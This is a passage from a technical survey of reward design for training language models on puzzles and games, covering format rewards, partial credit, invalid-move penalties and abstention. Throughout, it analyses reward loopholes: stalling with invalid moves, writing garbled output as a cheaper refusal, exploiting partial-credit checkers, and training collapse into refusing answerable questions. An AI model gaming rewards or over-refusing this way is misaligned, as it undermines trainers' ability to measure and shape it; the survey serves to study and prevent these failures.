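| 8 + 6 + 2 + 1 | equals 17 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 8 × 6 ÷ 2 | leaves out the 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 + 8 + 6 + 2 | uses 8 twice, leaves out the 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

When no rollout solves the puzzle, the *Back on Track* reward still teaches the model to use the right numbers. The other two rewards give the same score to a wrong total and a repeated number. The stricter condition seems better for a model that already uses the tags, because it rewards something the model hasn't yet learned.

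A prompt can also conflict with the checker. In the Countdown prompt from Oumi, an open-source training platform, each number "can only be used once", which most readers would take to allow leaving one out. But Oumi's reward code requires the expression to use every number exactly once, so a model that leaves one out, as in 8 × 6 ÷ 2, fails even though it has arguably followed its instructions.

The parser can also miss a correct answer. In *Making RLOO Learn From Better Signals*, Malhotra and Ding studied Countdown with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model that wrote almost four pairs of answer tags per output. Their checker scored only the last pair. In 75 of 800 outputs, the last answer was wrong but an earlier one was right. For example, given the numbers 44, 19 and 35 and the target 98, the model first wrote (44 + 19) + 35, which is correct, but later switched to an expression that equals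 63.

Rewarding a correct answer anywhere in the output would credit these cases but encourage the repeated guessing that Xie and colleagues saw. Malhotra and Ding instead added a training term that favours stopping at the first correct answer. This raised accuracy only from 30.6% to 32.6% in their matched comparison, while their main run with the ordinary reward reached 49.6%. Allowing only one pair of answer tags is simpler, but it would at first count many of this model's outputs as malformed.

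### Valid Sudoku grids that solve the wrong puzzle

A Sudoku answer that satisfies every row, column and box is still wrong if it changes a digit printed in the puzzle. Cerebras' *From Zero to Sudoku Hero* (2025) counts this failure separately from format errors and broken constraints. Qwen3-8B-Base did worse on 4 × 4 puzzles shown as plain grids than on those in other layouts, mainly because it gave valid solutions to different puzzles.

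In Sudoku, a reward only for obeying the row, column and box rules would be easy to exploit, because the model could memorise one valid grid and write it every time. So the checker first has to confirm that the answer keeps the digits given in the puzzle.

Many trainers don't check the constraints and instead reward the share of cells that match the solution. *GDSD* (2026) counts only cells that were empty in the original puzzle, so a model gets no reward for copying the printed digits. As described, this method also gives full marks to a grid that changes a printed digit but fills every empty cell correctly. *DiffThinker* (2025) appears to count the whole grid, in which case a model that copied a half-filled puzzle and wrote anything in the other cells would get at least 0.5.

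GDSD also turns some format errors into apparent Sudoku errors. It reads a 4 × 4 answer as a string of 16 digits, adding zeros at the end if the string is too short and cutting off any extra digits if it is too long. If the model leaves out the second digit, every later digit shifts one place to the left and most of the grid is marked wrong. Reading the answer row by row would limit the errors to one row.

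### Where partial credit helps and misleads

Partial credit is most useful when complete solutions are rare. A 2 × 2 jigsaw has 24 possible arrangements, so eight random guesses include the right one about 29% of the time. For a 3 × 3 jigsaw, which has 362,880 arrangements, the chance is about 0.002%. *DiffThinker* uses partial rewards because its language models solved too few puzzles to learn from a reward given only for complete solutions.

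A model can earn partial credit on a jigsaw without trying to solve it. If it gives every piece the same position, exactly one piece is right. With four pieces, that scores 0.25, which is also the average for a random arrangement. *Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs* (2025) prevents this by giving an accuracy reward of 0 to any answer that doesn't use each position exactly once. It also discounts partly correct arrangements, so that a nearly solved puzzle scores well below a solved one.

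DiffThinker's jigsaw reward checks only the number of pieces, so an answer that gives every piece the same position would still earn something. The same is true of Jigsaw-R1's reward as described. The stated format rule requires a grid of whole numbers but doesn't mention repeats, so such an answer to a 2 × 2 puzzle would earn 0.75 out of 1.5, including the format reward. Neither paper reports that its models did this. Sudoku has a similar weakness, since writing the same digit in every empty cell of a 4 × 4 grid gets about a quarter of them right.

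Cell-by-cell credit and constraint checks can also rank answers differently. If a model solves a 4 × 4 Sudoku but swaps every 1 with every 2, the grid obeys all the row, column and box rules, but half its cells are wrong. A grid with one wrong cell breaks several rules. Cell-by-cell credit scores the second grid higher, which is probably what a trainer wants, because that grid is much closer to the solution.

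Penalizing broken constraints doesn't necessarily help. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) trained models on zebra puzzles, where the solver matches people to properties such as houses and pets, and scored their reasoning steps. Its full method penalized contradictions and rewarded new deductions. When the researchers kept the penalty but removed the reward for new deductions, final accuracy was lower than when they removed both. They suggest that the penalty alone showed the model what to avoid but didn't guide it towards a solution.

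### Whether an instruction-following model needs a format reward

As in chess, a format reward does little for a model that already uses the format. *Jigsaw-R1* suggests that some models can learn the format quickly even if they struggle with it at first, because rewards rose rapidly without prior fine-tuning on examples. Adding that fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's later average on other visual tasks from 60.9% to 58.9%.

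*Logic-RL* compared a base model, which has had only pretraining, with the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Their training curves were nearly identical, and the instruction-tuned model ended slightly more accurate. But both runs used the format reward, so they don't show whether either model needed it.

None of the studies of knights and knaves, Countdown, Sudoku or jigsaws described here compares otherwise identical runs with and without a format reward. The nearest test is in *TPRU* (2026), which trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to understand sequences and procedures in images. Removing the format reward lowered accuracy on TPRU's own test from 75.7% to 74.4%, and scores did not fall much on other benchmarks, including one built from LEGO puzzles. The loss is small and, with only one run of each kind, could be due to chance.

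Results from other tasks vary much more:

| Task | With format reward or penalty | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75.9% | 71.7% |
| Multilingual mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 64.7% | 61.6% |
| Visual reasoning | 51.3% | 50.0% |
| Answering two questions at once by searching | 46.6% | 70.9% |

*Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) reports the mathematics results. They are the clearest evidence that an instruction-tuned model can still benefit from a format reward, because the 7B model started at 67.2% and lost almost half of its improvement without one. *ATLAS* (2026) reports the visual result, in which the model produced readable answers less reliably without the format reward.

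The last row is from *MEM1* (2025), which used a much harsher rule that ended the turn and deducted 1 point for wrong tags. The model learned faster but performed much worse by the end of training. The researchers suspect that it settled on short, valid answers before finding good ways to reason.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) found similar harm in mathematics with base models. An answer outside the required box scored −1 even if it was correct, which punished good reasoning from models that hadn't learned to use the box. Yet *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) found that a format reward helped base models most. In that study, a wrong answer in the right format earned a bonus λ, and a correct answer in the wrong format earned 1 − λ. If λ is below 0.5, a correct answer earns more than a wrong one regardless of format.

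This suggests that the ranking of outputs matters more than whether the format has its own reward. *SynCo* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0.9 for a correct answer that the checker can recover from the wrong format, and 0 for everything else. For a puzzle model that already follows instructions, this scheme looks like a better default than Jigsaw-R1's 0.5, because a wrong answer gets no reward for good formatting and a correct solution with a misplaced tag still gets most of the reward. The scheme needs a parser that can find the answer without the tags.

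Some evidence supports keeping a small separate reward for format. *PrAg-PO* (2026) found that simple additive format rewards often worked best in mathematics, though a complicated rule that limited the text after the final answer to fewer than 70 characters led to early collapse. *What Broke & Why* (2026) instead argues that format should earn a reward only when the answer is right. A weak model that rarely solves a puzzle probably needs the separate reward, as the table of eight outputs suggests, but a strong one probably doesn't.

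A trainer can decide much about the format reward before the run by counting how often the starting model uses the format. *Discrete Tilt Matching* (2026) dropped two of its format rewards in mathematics because they were nearly always zero. In that situation, an easier format may help more than a larger reward. Cerebras found that Qwen3-8B-Base rarely used the usual thinking tags, so it switched to tags containing the word "reasoning". It then raised the model's accuracy on 4 × 4 Sudokus from 14% to 97% with reinforcement learning alone, but didn't test how much the new tags contributed.

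## Penalties over many turns in text and board games

A puzzle answer is usually one output with one score, but a game can contain dozens of outputs from the same player. The trainer must then decide which outputs earned the reward, a problem called credit assignment.

The number of outputs per game depends on the player as well as the game. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) ran two open models on 303 text games, with a limit of 512 turns per game. Qwen3.5-4B averaged 72.8 turns per game, and the stronger Qwen3.8-27B averaged 23.9. The weaker model therefore had about three times as many chances per game to produce an invalid output.

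### Which outputs pay for a mistake

Suppose a model produces four outputs in a game and the third is invalid. The game continues, and the trainer deducts 1 point. The table shows how much of that deduction three scoring methods assign to each output.

| Output | Whole-game score | Rewards from this turn on | This turn alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, valid | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2, valid | −1 | −1 | 0 |
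| 3, invalid | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4, valid | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Creus Castanyer and colleagues use the whole-game score. They sum each game's rewards, subtract the group's average and give the result to every token the model wrote in that game. An invalid output in a won game therefore gets the same positive advantage as the winning moves. Training discourages such outputs only if games containing them score lower on average, and because chance also affects who wins, that difference can take many games to appear.

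Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, count only the rewards from each turn onwards. They trained Qwen3-4B by self-play, in which one model plays both sides, on tic-tac-toe, a tiny form of poker called Kuhn Poker, and a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. For turn k of a game with K turns, the return and the advantage are

Rₖ = rₖ + rₖ₊₁ + … + r_K

Aₖ = Rₖ − mean(R)

The mean covers every turn by players in the same role, so the trainer compares first movers only with other first movers. This helps in tic-tac-toe, where moving first is an advantage.

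This method protects valid moves that come after a mistake but not those that come before it. In MARSHAL, an invalid output ends the game with a 10-point penalty, so all the valid moves come before the mistake. Each valid output receives a reward of 0.05. If the fourth output is invalid, the returns for the four turns are −9.85, −9.90, −9.95 and −10 (leaving out a small reward for length), so training discourages the three valid moves almost as strongly as the mistake. The same moves occur in games without mistakes, which corrects this over time, but the extra noise slows learning.

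To attribute the mistake to the turn where it happened, the trainer needs an estimate of how the game would otherwise have gone. This estimate can come from a critic, a network or extra output layer trained to predict future reward. If the critic predicts 9.8 points from a position and the invalid output leads to 9.5, the advantage is −0.3 even though the model won. Schmied and colleagues use a critic for tic-tac-toe. *MAGE* instead uses GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken in the same state. This comparison requires several rollouts to reach the same state, which happens often in tic-tac-toe but would be rare in the middle of a chess game.

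### Summing before normalising

Yuan and colleagues also changed the order of the calculation. An earlier form of GRPO for step-by-step rewards normalises each reward first and then adds up the remaining ones. A large penalty makes that order misleading. Suppose a batch contains two tic-tac-toe games. The model lost one legally in four turns and received −2 for the loss, while the other ended with an invalid output on the second turn. The table omits division by the standard deviation, which would only rescale the first column of results.

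| Output | Reward | Subtract the mean, then sum | Sum, then subtract the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal loss, turn 1 | 0.05 | +6.03 | +2.78 |
| Legal loss, turn 2 | 0.05 | +4.03 | +2.73 |
| Legal loss, turn 3 | 0.05 | +2.02 | +2.68 |
| Legal loss, turn 4 | −1.95 | +0.01 | +2.63 |
| Invalid game, turn 1 | 0.05 | −6.03 | −5.38 |
| Invalid game, turn 2 | −10 | −8.04 | −5.43 |

The −10 penalty pulls the average reward per turn down to about −1.96, so subtracting that average gives an ordinary valid turn +2.01. Adding up the remaining turns then gives an opening move more credit only because more turns follow it. Summing the rewards before subtracting the average removes this effect. The lost game still gets positive advantages in both columns, a distortion that any oversized penalty can cause.

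The length of a game also affects how much each output counts. Yuan and colleagues average over the turns of each game, so an invalid output on the first turn gets the full weight of its game, while one on the fifth turn gets a fifth of that weight. Creus Castanyer and colleagues average over all the tokens in a batch, so a long invalid output has more influence than a short one.

### Ending the game, losing a turn or trying again

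Ending the game when the model makes an error gives a clear signal, but small untrained models make errors so often that most games in a long text environment would stop within a few turns.

In GlyphBench's training runs, a player who gives an invalid output does nothing that turn. How much this hurts depends on the situation, since standing still may be harmless in an empty maze but fatal next to an enemy. In some board games, it would even help. In chess, for example, a player in zugzwang has only legal moves that worsen their position, so they would gain from passing with an invalid output. In such games, a lost turn violates the ordering condition unless the trainer also deducts points.

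*VLM Q-Learning* (Grigsby, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains small vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on card games, BabyAI (a set of navigation tasks) and clicking tasks in a web browser. After an invalid reply, the model gets an error message and another try. It loses 1 or 2 points for each invalid reply, and three or five in a row end the episode with a larger penalty. The model loses points for its first mistake even if the retry succeeds, which avoids the problem of scoring only the final attempt.

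Their critic works at a finer level than the turn. It estimates the value of each token, and the model learns to imitate a token only if

Q(h, a) > average Q(h, ·) + β

where h is the model's internal state before the token, Q(h, a) is the expected future reward after token a, the average is over the tokens the model might have written, and β is a threshold. The model can therefore copy the correct syntax of a poor move without copying the choice of move.

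Discounting weakens the larger penalty's effect on earlier tokens. Grigsby and colleagues multiply future reward by 0.995 for every token, so in BabyAI the 200-point penalty for a timeout counts as only about 16 points when the timeout is 500 tokens away. The 1-point penalty for an invalid reply comes at the end of that reply, so it is discounted much less.

For a short board game, combining a small penalty for each failed attempt with a forfeit score below that of a loss looks like a good compromise. If a loss scores −1, for example, the trainer could deduct 0.1 for each failed attempt and, after three failures, score the game as a forfeit at −1.5. The model would still reach late positions, and it could never gain by failing on purpose.

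### Published penalties beside the value of a loss

Penalties in single-player tasks vary widely too. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on puzzles and text environments and deducted 0.1 for a badly formatted response. *Quickstart*, a guide to training with the RAGEN software on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, sets the deduction at 1.

| Setting | Invalid output | What happens next | For comparison |
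|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, tic-tac-toe | −10 (valid: +0.05) | game ends | loss: −2 or −4 |
| *MAGE* | −0.5 | discussed below | loss: −10; no clear result: 0 |
| Schmied and colleagues, tic-tac-toe | −5 | random move | loss: −1 |
| Grigsby and colleagues, card games | −2 | retry, with a timeout after 3 in a row | timeout: −10 |
| Grigsby and colleagues, BabyAI | −1 | retry, with a timeout after 5 in a row | timeout: −200 |
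| Grigsby and colleagues, browser | −2 | retry, with a timeout after 5 in a row | timeout: −10 |
| Wang and colleagues | −0.1 | – | single-player tasks |
| RAGEN, Sokoban guide | −1 | – | single-player task |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | lost turn | game continues | total score: −1 to 1 |

Schmied and colleagues set the penalty for an invalid output at five times the penalty for a loss, while *MAGE* sets it at one twentieth. The difference in practice may not match these ratios, because Schmied and colleagues normalise the game's own rewards during training to keep the invalid-output penalty from dominating.

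The MARSHAL row has two values for a loss because the paper's description is inconsistent. Yuan and colleagues say they multiply tic-tac-toe rewards by 2 to bring the maximum to 4, but a win is worth only 1 before the multiplication, which would make the maximum 2. With either value, the penalty meets the ordering condition but is large enough to risk reinforcing lost games. By the formula for groups without draws, lost games are reinforced when a batch has fewer than two wins for every invalid game if a loss is worth −2, or fewer than three wins for every four invalid games if it is worth −4.

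The reward of 0.05 for a valid output probably matters little. Yuan and colleagues also describe a penalty for long responses, but as printed their formula is a bonus for short ones. It adds about 0.5 points, ten times the reward for validity, to an 11-token response and nothing to a response of 2,048 tokens or more.

The model trained on all three games improved by 28.7% on Leduc Hold'em, a larger poker game, and by 22.9% on a harder version of Hanabi, neither of which was used in its training. Yuan and colleagues mainly compare their method with SPIRAL, an earlier self-play method for purely competitive games. Because they compare complete training methods, the results can't show how much the penalty contributed.

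### Could a model gain by stalling in MAGE?

MAGE's small penalty may let a losing model stall until its turns run out and score 0 minus its penalties instead of −10.

The turn limits determine how much stalling could cost. The table shows the total penalty if every turn in an episode is invalid.

| Task | Turn limit | Total penalty at 0.5 per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn Poker | 6 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 7 | 3.5 |
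| Tic-tac-toe | 8 | 4 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 10 | 5 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 12 | 6 |

All of these totals are below 10, with the possible exception of Sokoban, where each turn contains three actions. If the penalty applied to every action, 21 invalid actions would lower the reward by 10.5, slightly more than a failure would.

Whether the loophole exists depends on whether the penalty applies per action, per turn or per game, and on whether an invalid move ends the game. MAGE's reward description gives the size of the penalty but doesn't specify either. In Sokoban and the other single-player tasks, running out of turns may count as failure, which would close the loophole there. The loophole is most plausible in tic-tac-toe, where an unfinished game has no winner.

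MAGE combines games in a way that reduces the penalty for early mistakes. The model plays three games in a row against the same opponent, and the reward for each game is its improvement on the one before. If penalties count towards a game's score, an invalid action in the first game lowers that game's reward by 0.5 and raises the second game's by the same amount. MAGE multiplies the next game's reward by 0.6, so the net penalty is about 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, ignoring a smaller discount within each game. In the last game, the penalty is the full 0.5. The values of wins and losses shrink in the same proportion, so stalling remains just as attractive relative to losing.

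The trained model clearly didn't learn to stall everywhere. It solved 66.4% of WebShop tasks at the first attempt and all of them within five. In tic-tac-toe it succeeded 67.2% of the time against a search program, compared with 41.4% for GiGPO alone. MAGE lists the 0.5 penalty among the settings shared by all its experiments, so the GiGPO baseline presumably had it too, and the penalty is unlikely to explain the difference. A trainer using similar numbers could remove the doubt about stalling by giving any game that ends through invalid actions a score below −10.

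### Did the penalties produce valid moves?

Schmied and colleagues make the strongest claim for a penalty. They found it essential for Gemma2 models of every size they trained, and report that deducting 5 points was enough to produce valid actions early in training. They don't give error rates with and without the penalty, so the size of the effect is unknown.

When the researchers removed the list of legal moves from the tic-tac-toe prompt, the average return after training fell from 0.75 to 0.45, so the penalty didn't make up for the missing information. One possible reason is that the penalty may apply only to format, not legality. The formula deducts 5 points when the parser finds none of the nine squares in the output. Read literally, it doesn't penalize a model for naming an occupied square.

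Schmied and colleagues' parser may also have helped. It takes the last answer it finds in the output, so the model can mention other moves first. They say this flexible approach led to better results than a more structured one.

Grigsby and colleagues show why a penalty alone may not be enough. A model that never writes a valid reply is penalized every time and has no better example to learn from. Sampling more randomly may not help, because there are far more possible invalid replies than valid ones. In BabyAI, they therefore replaced the model's replies with random valid actions, at first always and eventually 10% of the time. The critic could then compare valid replies with penalized ones. The share of valid actions jumped, and the success rate later rose to nearly 100%. The run used the penalty and the random actions together, so it doesn't show what either would have done alone.

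Their browser experiment had no random valid actions, because which commands are valid depends on the page. The researchers collected about 364,000 actions from four models and deliberately included many bad commands. MoonDream2, the weakest of the models, started with no successes. After learning to imitate the whole collection, it solved 16.7% of tab-clicking tasks. With the critic's filter, it solved 66.5%. The critic had learned from both the penalties and the rewards for success, so the filter could remove valid but useless commands as well as invalid ones.

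### RAGEN and the Echo Trap

Wang and colleagues mostly trained Qwen2.5 models with half a billion parameters. Besides Sokoban, they used Frozen Lake, a grid game in which moves can have random results. Each episode allowed up to five turns and ten actions. The researchers compared GRPO with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a critic.

Many runs improved at first and then collapsed. The models began with varied reasoning, settled into a few repeated phrases and then played worse. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap. On Frozen Lake with PPO, rewards became much less varied around step 40, while the model was still playing well, and the average reward collapsed around step 90. Runs usually didn't recover after a sudden jump in the size of the updates. PPO collapsed later than GRPO on Sokoban, but GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake, where randomness makes the predictions of PPO's critic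 less reliable.

The format penalty was part of the general training settings, and several results suggest that it wasn't the main cause of the collapse:

- Training on WebShop, with a larger model, improved steadily under the same general settings.
- On Frozen Lake with PPO, training only on the half of the starting positions with the most varied rewards prevented the collapse. Keeping three quarters of them delayed it from step 100 to step 140.
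- In GlyphBench, training on the game Snake also collapsed at high learning rates, although invalid outputs there cost only a turn.

The penalty could still have contributed to the collapse under GRPO. Suppose all 16 rollouts from one position fail in the same way, and one also has a formatting error. GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of −3.87 and the others +0.26, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 1. The update then reinforces 15 failures because their tags were correct. With a penalty of 0.1, the standard deviation of this group's rewards is only 0.024, so a filter that keeps the groups with the most varied rewards would usually drop it. Some of the filter's benefit may therefore come from removing updates that concern only format. This effect can't fully explain the collapse, because PPO runs collapsed too, and PPO doesn't normalise rewards within such groups.

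Splitting the variance of the rewards into outcome and format terms would show how much each contributes. If the rewards become less varied while format errors stay rare, the games are all ending the same way.

Wang and colleagues used the penalty to encourage structured reasoning, but on Sokoban the average reasoning section shrank from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps. Even a very short section avoids the penalty if it is inside the right tags.

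In a game of many turns, the harm from a formatting error also depends on how many moves each output contains. Allowing six actions per turn instead of one raised success on Sokoban from 12.1% to 33.6%, and allowing seven lowered it to 22.3%. Much of the gain probably came from having enough moves to finish the puzzle. But if the parser rejects an output with six moves, the model loses all six, so the error sets it back further even though the penalty is the same.

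### Prompts and parsers in GlyphBench

A model can play an illegal or useless move because it has misread the board, and a clearer prompt may fix that with less effort than a penalty. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested this by showing models the same states of Craftax, a game of exploration and crafting, in three formats: the game's original text display, which lists each of the 99 visible squares with its coordinates; GlyphBench's grid of symbols with a legend; and an image.

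All three tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored highest on average with the grid. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 11.4% of the maximum reward with the grid, 3.7% with the image and 0.3% with the list of coordinates. Each average comes from only five games. The formats also differ in content, since the grid includes the player's absolute position and the list doesn't.

The advantage was less consistent in other games. Across five models and four environments from BALROG, a benchmark built on existing games, the grid raised average progress in 12 of 20 cases, left it unchanged in five and lowered it in three. GPT-6 Astra improved from 65% to 85% on the dungeon game MiniHack, even though the original prompt already contained a text map. The choice of symbols or the legend may therefore matter as well as the layout. All of these scores measure overall play, so they can't show whether the models made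 fewer invalid moves or better valid ones.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues also compared two harnesses, meaning the code that builds the prompt, stores the history and reads the answer. The basic harness supplies the rules and the conversation so far. The second adds strategic advice and a memory that the model updates in separate calls. With more reasoning, Sol's score levelled off near 11% in the basic harness and reached 15.8% in the second. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna did better in the basic harness at the setting they compared.

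Both harnesses read the move from a final action tag, so this comparison can't measure the effect of the parser. The prompt in the harness with memory includes an instruction to discuss possible moves in plain text and a note that only the final tag counts, which is one way to keep the parser from picking the wrong move.

GlyphBench's training results also show that a model can learn across many games when the only consequence of an invalid output is a lost turn. One Qwen3.5-4B model trained on 100 tasks raised its average score on new instances of those tasks from 0.012 to 0.319 in 100 updates. There was no matching run that deducted points for invalid outputs, so it is unclear whether a penalty would have sped up learning.

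## When the model stops answering

A penalty for mistakes lowers the expected reward of every risky answer, which makes giving no answer more attractive. A model can abstain openly, by writing "I don't know" or resigning, or in effect, by producing text that the parser can't read. Whether either option increases the model's reward depends on how it is scored compared with a mistake.

### The abstention threshold

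Suppose a correct answer scores +1, abstention 0 and an error −λ. If the model would be right with probability p, answering has an expected score of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p − λ(1 − p)

This is above 0 only if

p > λ / (1 + λ)

If a correct answer scores 1, no answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −1, a model maximizes its expected reward by answering only when its chance of being right is above 50%. If a wrong answer scores −10, that threshold rises to about 91%. Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970.

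By the same rule, a model with accuracy p does better to abstain once the penalty λ exceeds a limit of p/(1 − p). For chess, suppose a legal move scores 1, an illegal move −λ and "I don't know" 0. Liu and colleagues found that, without a list of legal moves, the untrained Qwen3-8B made legal moves 9.8% of the time, so abstaining would be the better choice at any penalty above 0.11. After supervised fine-tuning, its legal rate was 66.3%, which raises the limit to about 2. With a list, the untrained model's legal rate was 96.2%, which puts the limit near 25. The real limits are lower because most legal moves score less than 1.

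### Reinforced Hesitation

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained language models with these three rewards and called the method Reinforced Hesitation. Their main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B and 80,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles with five to seven characters. About a third of the puzzles were hard, with more nested conditions and "if and only if" statements. They prompted the model to write "I don't know" if it wasn't confident. Each run lasted 312 updates with eight rollouts per puzzle. The runs differed only in λ, except for small changes to the settings at λ = 0.

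| Penalty λ | Chance of being right needed to answer | Wrong answers | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | about 15% | almost none |
| 1 | 50% | below 2% | about 10% of easy puzzles, 60% of hard ones |
| 2 and 5 | 67% and 83% | below 2% | 5–10% of easy puzzles, 60–95% of hard ones |
| 10 | 91% | below 1% | about 10% of easy puzzles, over 95% of hard ones |
| 20 | 95% | none | every puzzle |

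The penalty also reduced the number of correct answers. With λ = 1, the model solved 77.5% of puzzles and abstained on 19.5%, whereas the model trained without a penalty solved 84%. The paper's error figures aren't fully consistent. The results for λ = 1 leave 3% for errors, but an appendix caption gives an error rate of 10–15% for penalties of 10 and above.

With λ = 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80, but the rate fell back to 10% by step 300. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret the spike as temporary over-caution while the model learned which puzzles it could solve. With λ = 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

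They found a milder version of the same trade-off on competition mathematics with Qwen3.5-4B. Raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.8%, but it also cut correct answers from 88.5% to 62.9%, and the model abstained on 34.4% of problems.

Stating the penalty in the prompt had much less effect than training with it. The researchers told 11 models from 2024 and 2025 that a wrong answer would lose them up to 100 points. The models still almost never abstained on school mathematics, and none abstained on a set of medical questions. Some abstained more often on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% to 20.8%.

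### Malformed output as a cheaper refusal

Mohamadi and colleagues also deduct 0.5λ for missing tags, malformed answers and outputs longer than 4,096 tokens. If that is all a malformed output costs, it is half the price of an error. This is harmless while the model can write "I don't know" for free. But many games offer no such option, and there the model gains by answering only if

p − λ(1 − p) > −0.5λ, or p > 0.5λ / (1 + λ)

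With λ = 1, garbled text is the better choice when the chance of success is below 25%. This threshold rises to 45% with λ = 10 and approaches 50% as the penalty grows.

A weak chess model would easily fall below this limit. Suppose a legal move scores 1, an illegal move −1 and a malformed output −0.5. A model whose moves are legal 9.8% of the time would average about −0.8 when it outputs a well-formed move and −0.5 when it doesn't. Training would then teach it to break the format, which the format penalty was meant to prevent.

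The paper's appendix suggests that the actual deduction was larger. At first, Qwen3-1.7B hit the length limit on about 90% of hard puzzles and 25% of easy ones. The researchers wanted shorter outputs and a clear difference in score between wrong answers and unreadable ones, so they scaled the format penalty with λ to preserve that difference when λ was large. For λ = 20, they give the ratio between the two scores as 2/3. This is correct only if a readable wrong answer scores −20 and an unreadable output receives both deductions, for a total of −30. A readable guess would then always score higher than garbled text, and the loophole wouldn't exist. Anyone who reuses these numbers should check that their code applies both penalties.

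### Why training can overshoot the threshold

Chow's rule treats each question separately, but an update to a language model affects its behaviour on many questions at once. Suppose the model is 95% accurate on the easy half of the training questions and 20% accurate on the hard half. With λ = 9, the average reward for answering is +0.5 on an easy question and −7 on a hard one. If the updates mostly change a general tendency to answer, the penalties on hard questions outweigh the rewards on easy ones, and the model stops answering both.

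In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) produced this effect with Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. They chose a mixture of questions on which answering everything would lose points, and the model's first token decided whether it answered or refused. On 500 questions that it could answer well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. All three repetitions gave the same result.

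Recovery is slow because the learning signal almost disappears once answers are rare. Let s be the probability of answering, v its log-odds, v₀ the log-odds before training and m the average score of an answer. The reward and the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy near the original model, change v in proportion to

reward: s(1 − s) × m

KL penalty: β × s(1 − s) × (v₀ − v)

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. At s = 0.5 the shared factor s(1 − s) is 0.25, and at s = 0.001 it is about 0.001, so both forces become 250 times weaker. The KL penalty also puts a low price on total refusal. For a model that originally answered 88% of questions, the price is about 2.1 times β, or 0.02 points with β = 0.01.

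A model can still recover. In a single run with a 7B model, Che and colleagues saw answers collapse by step 10 and return only after more than 6,000 updates. Most of the game-training runs described so far lasted a few hundred updates, so a similar collapse in them would look permanent.

Standard GRPO adds another distortion when only one rollout in a group answers. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, that rollout's advantage is the same size whether it is right or wrong, whatever λ is. The effective penalty is then 1, so the model is rewarded on average for answering when it has more than a 50% chance of being right, even if the trainer chose λ = 10 to require 91%. GRPO can therefore make a model refuse too much while answers are common and then, once they are rare, push it to answer questions it should skip under the chosen penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues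 avoided this by using Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

### A race between refusing and improving

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, measured how far the penalty can exceed the threshold before a model stops answering, using math problems rather than a game. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. When the model answered, it was right 70.1% of the time, so its threshold penalty was 0.701/0.299 = 2.34. After 100 updates, they tested it on 500 new problems.

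| Penalty | Multiple of the threshold penalty | Accuracy needed to answer | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

At four times the threshold, the model refused even the problems it had solved in all eight samples before training. Under Chow's rule, it would have answered nearly all of those, so it was refusing too often, and not only on hard problems.

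In the run at 1.25 times the threshold, the model kept answering because its accuracy when answering rose above the required 75% within 40 updates. In the two runs at four times the threshold, accuracy reached only 77% and 80%, short of the required 90%, and the model stopped answering between steps 40 and 80. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race, since a model improves at answering only while it still produces answers.

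Their best evidence for the race comes from a logic task in which a safe reward went to an unproved claim. In a control condition, they rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start but no increase as the model improved. Below the threshold for honest answers, all nine control runs collapsed, while five of the nine matching runs with properly checked answers survived.

The race could also explain the temporary spike in Reinforced Hesitation. The puzzle model's 84% accuracy without a penalty implies a threshold penalty of about 5.3, so λ = 10 is about twice the threshold and λ = 20 almost four times. On competition mathematics, λ = 10 was only about 1.3 times that task's threshold and didn't cause a collapse. These multiples are rough because they use accuracy after training, which was probably higher than at the start.

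The one example from a game used a small image network as the player, not a language model. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) built mazes with a difficult route to a goal, worth 1, and an easy route to a safe square, worth c. Hitting a wall or running out of time scored 0. With c = 0.4, the agent soon went to the safe square every time, both under GRPO and RLOO, a method that compares each rollout with the average of the others. Under RLOO, every tested value of c from 0.3 upwards gave the same result. At 0.2 the agent still reached the goal sometimes but soon stopped improving, and at 0.1 it stopped using the safe square.

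### A fault in chess, a skill elsewhere

A model gains nothing by abstaining in a game that requires a move. ChessArena, for example, has no option to resign, so "I don't know" is an invalid output that leads to a retry and eventually to a forfeit, while even a poor legal move would keep the game going.

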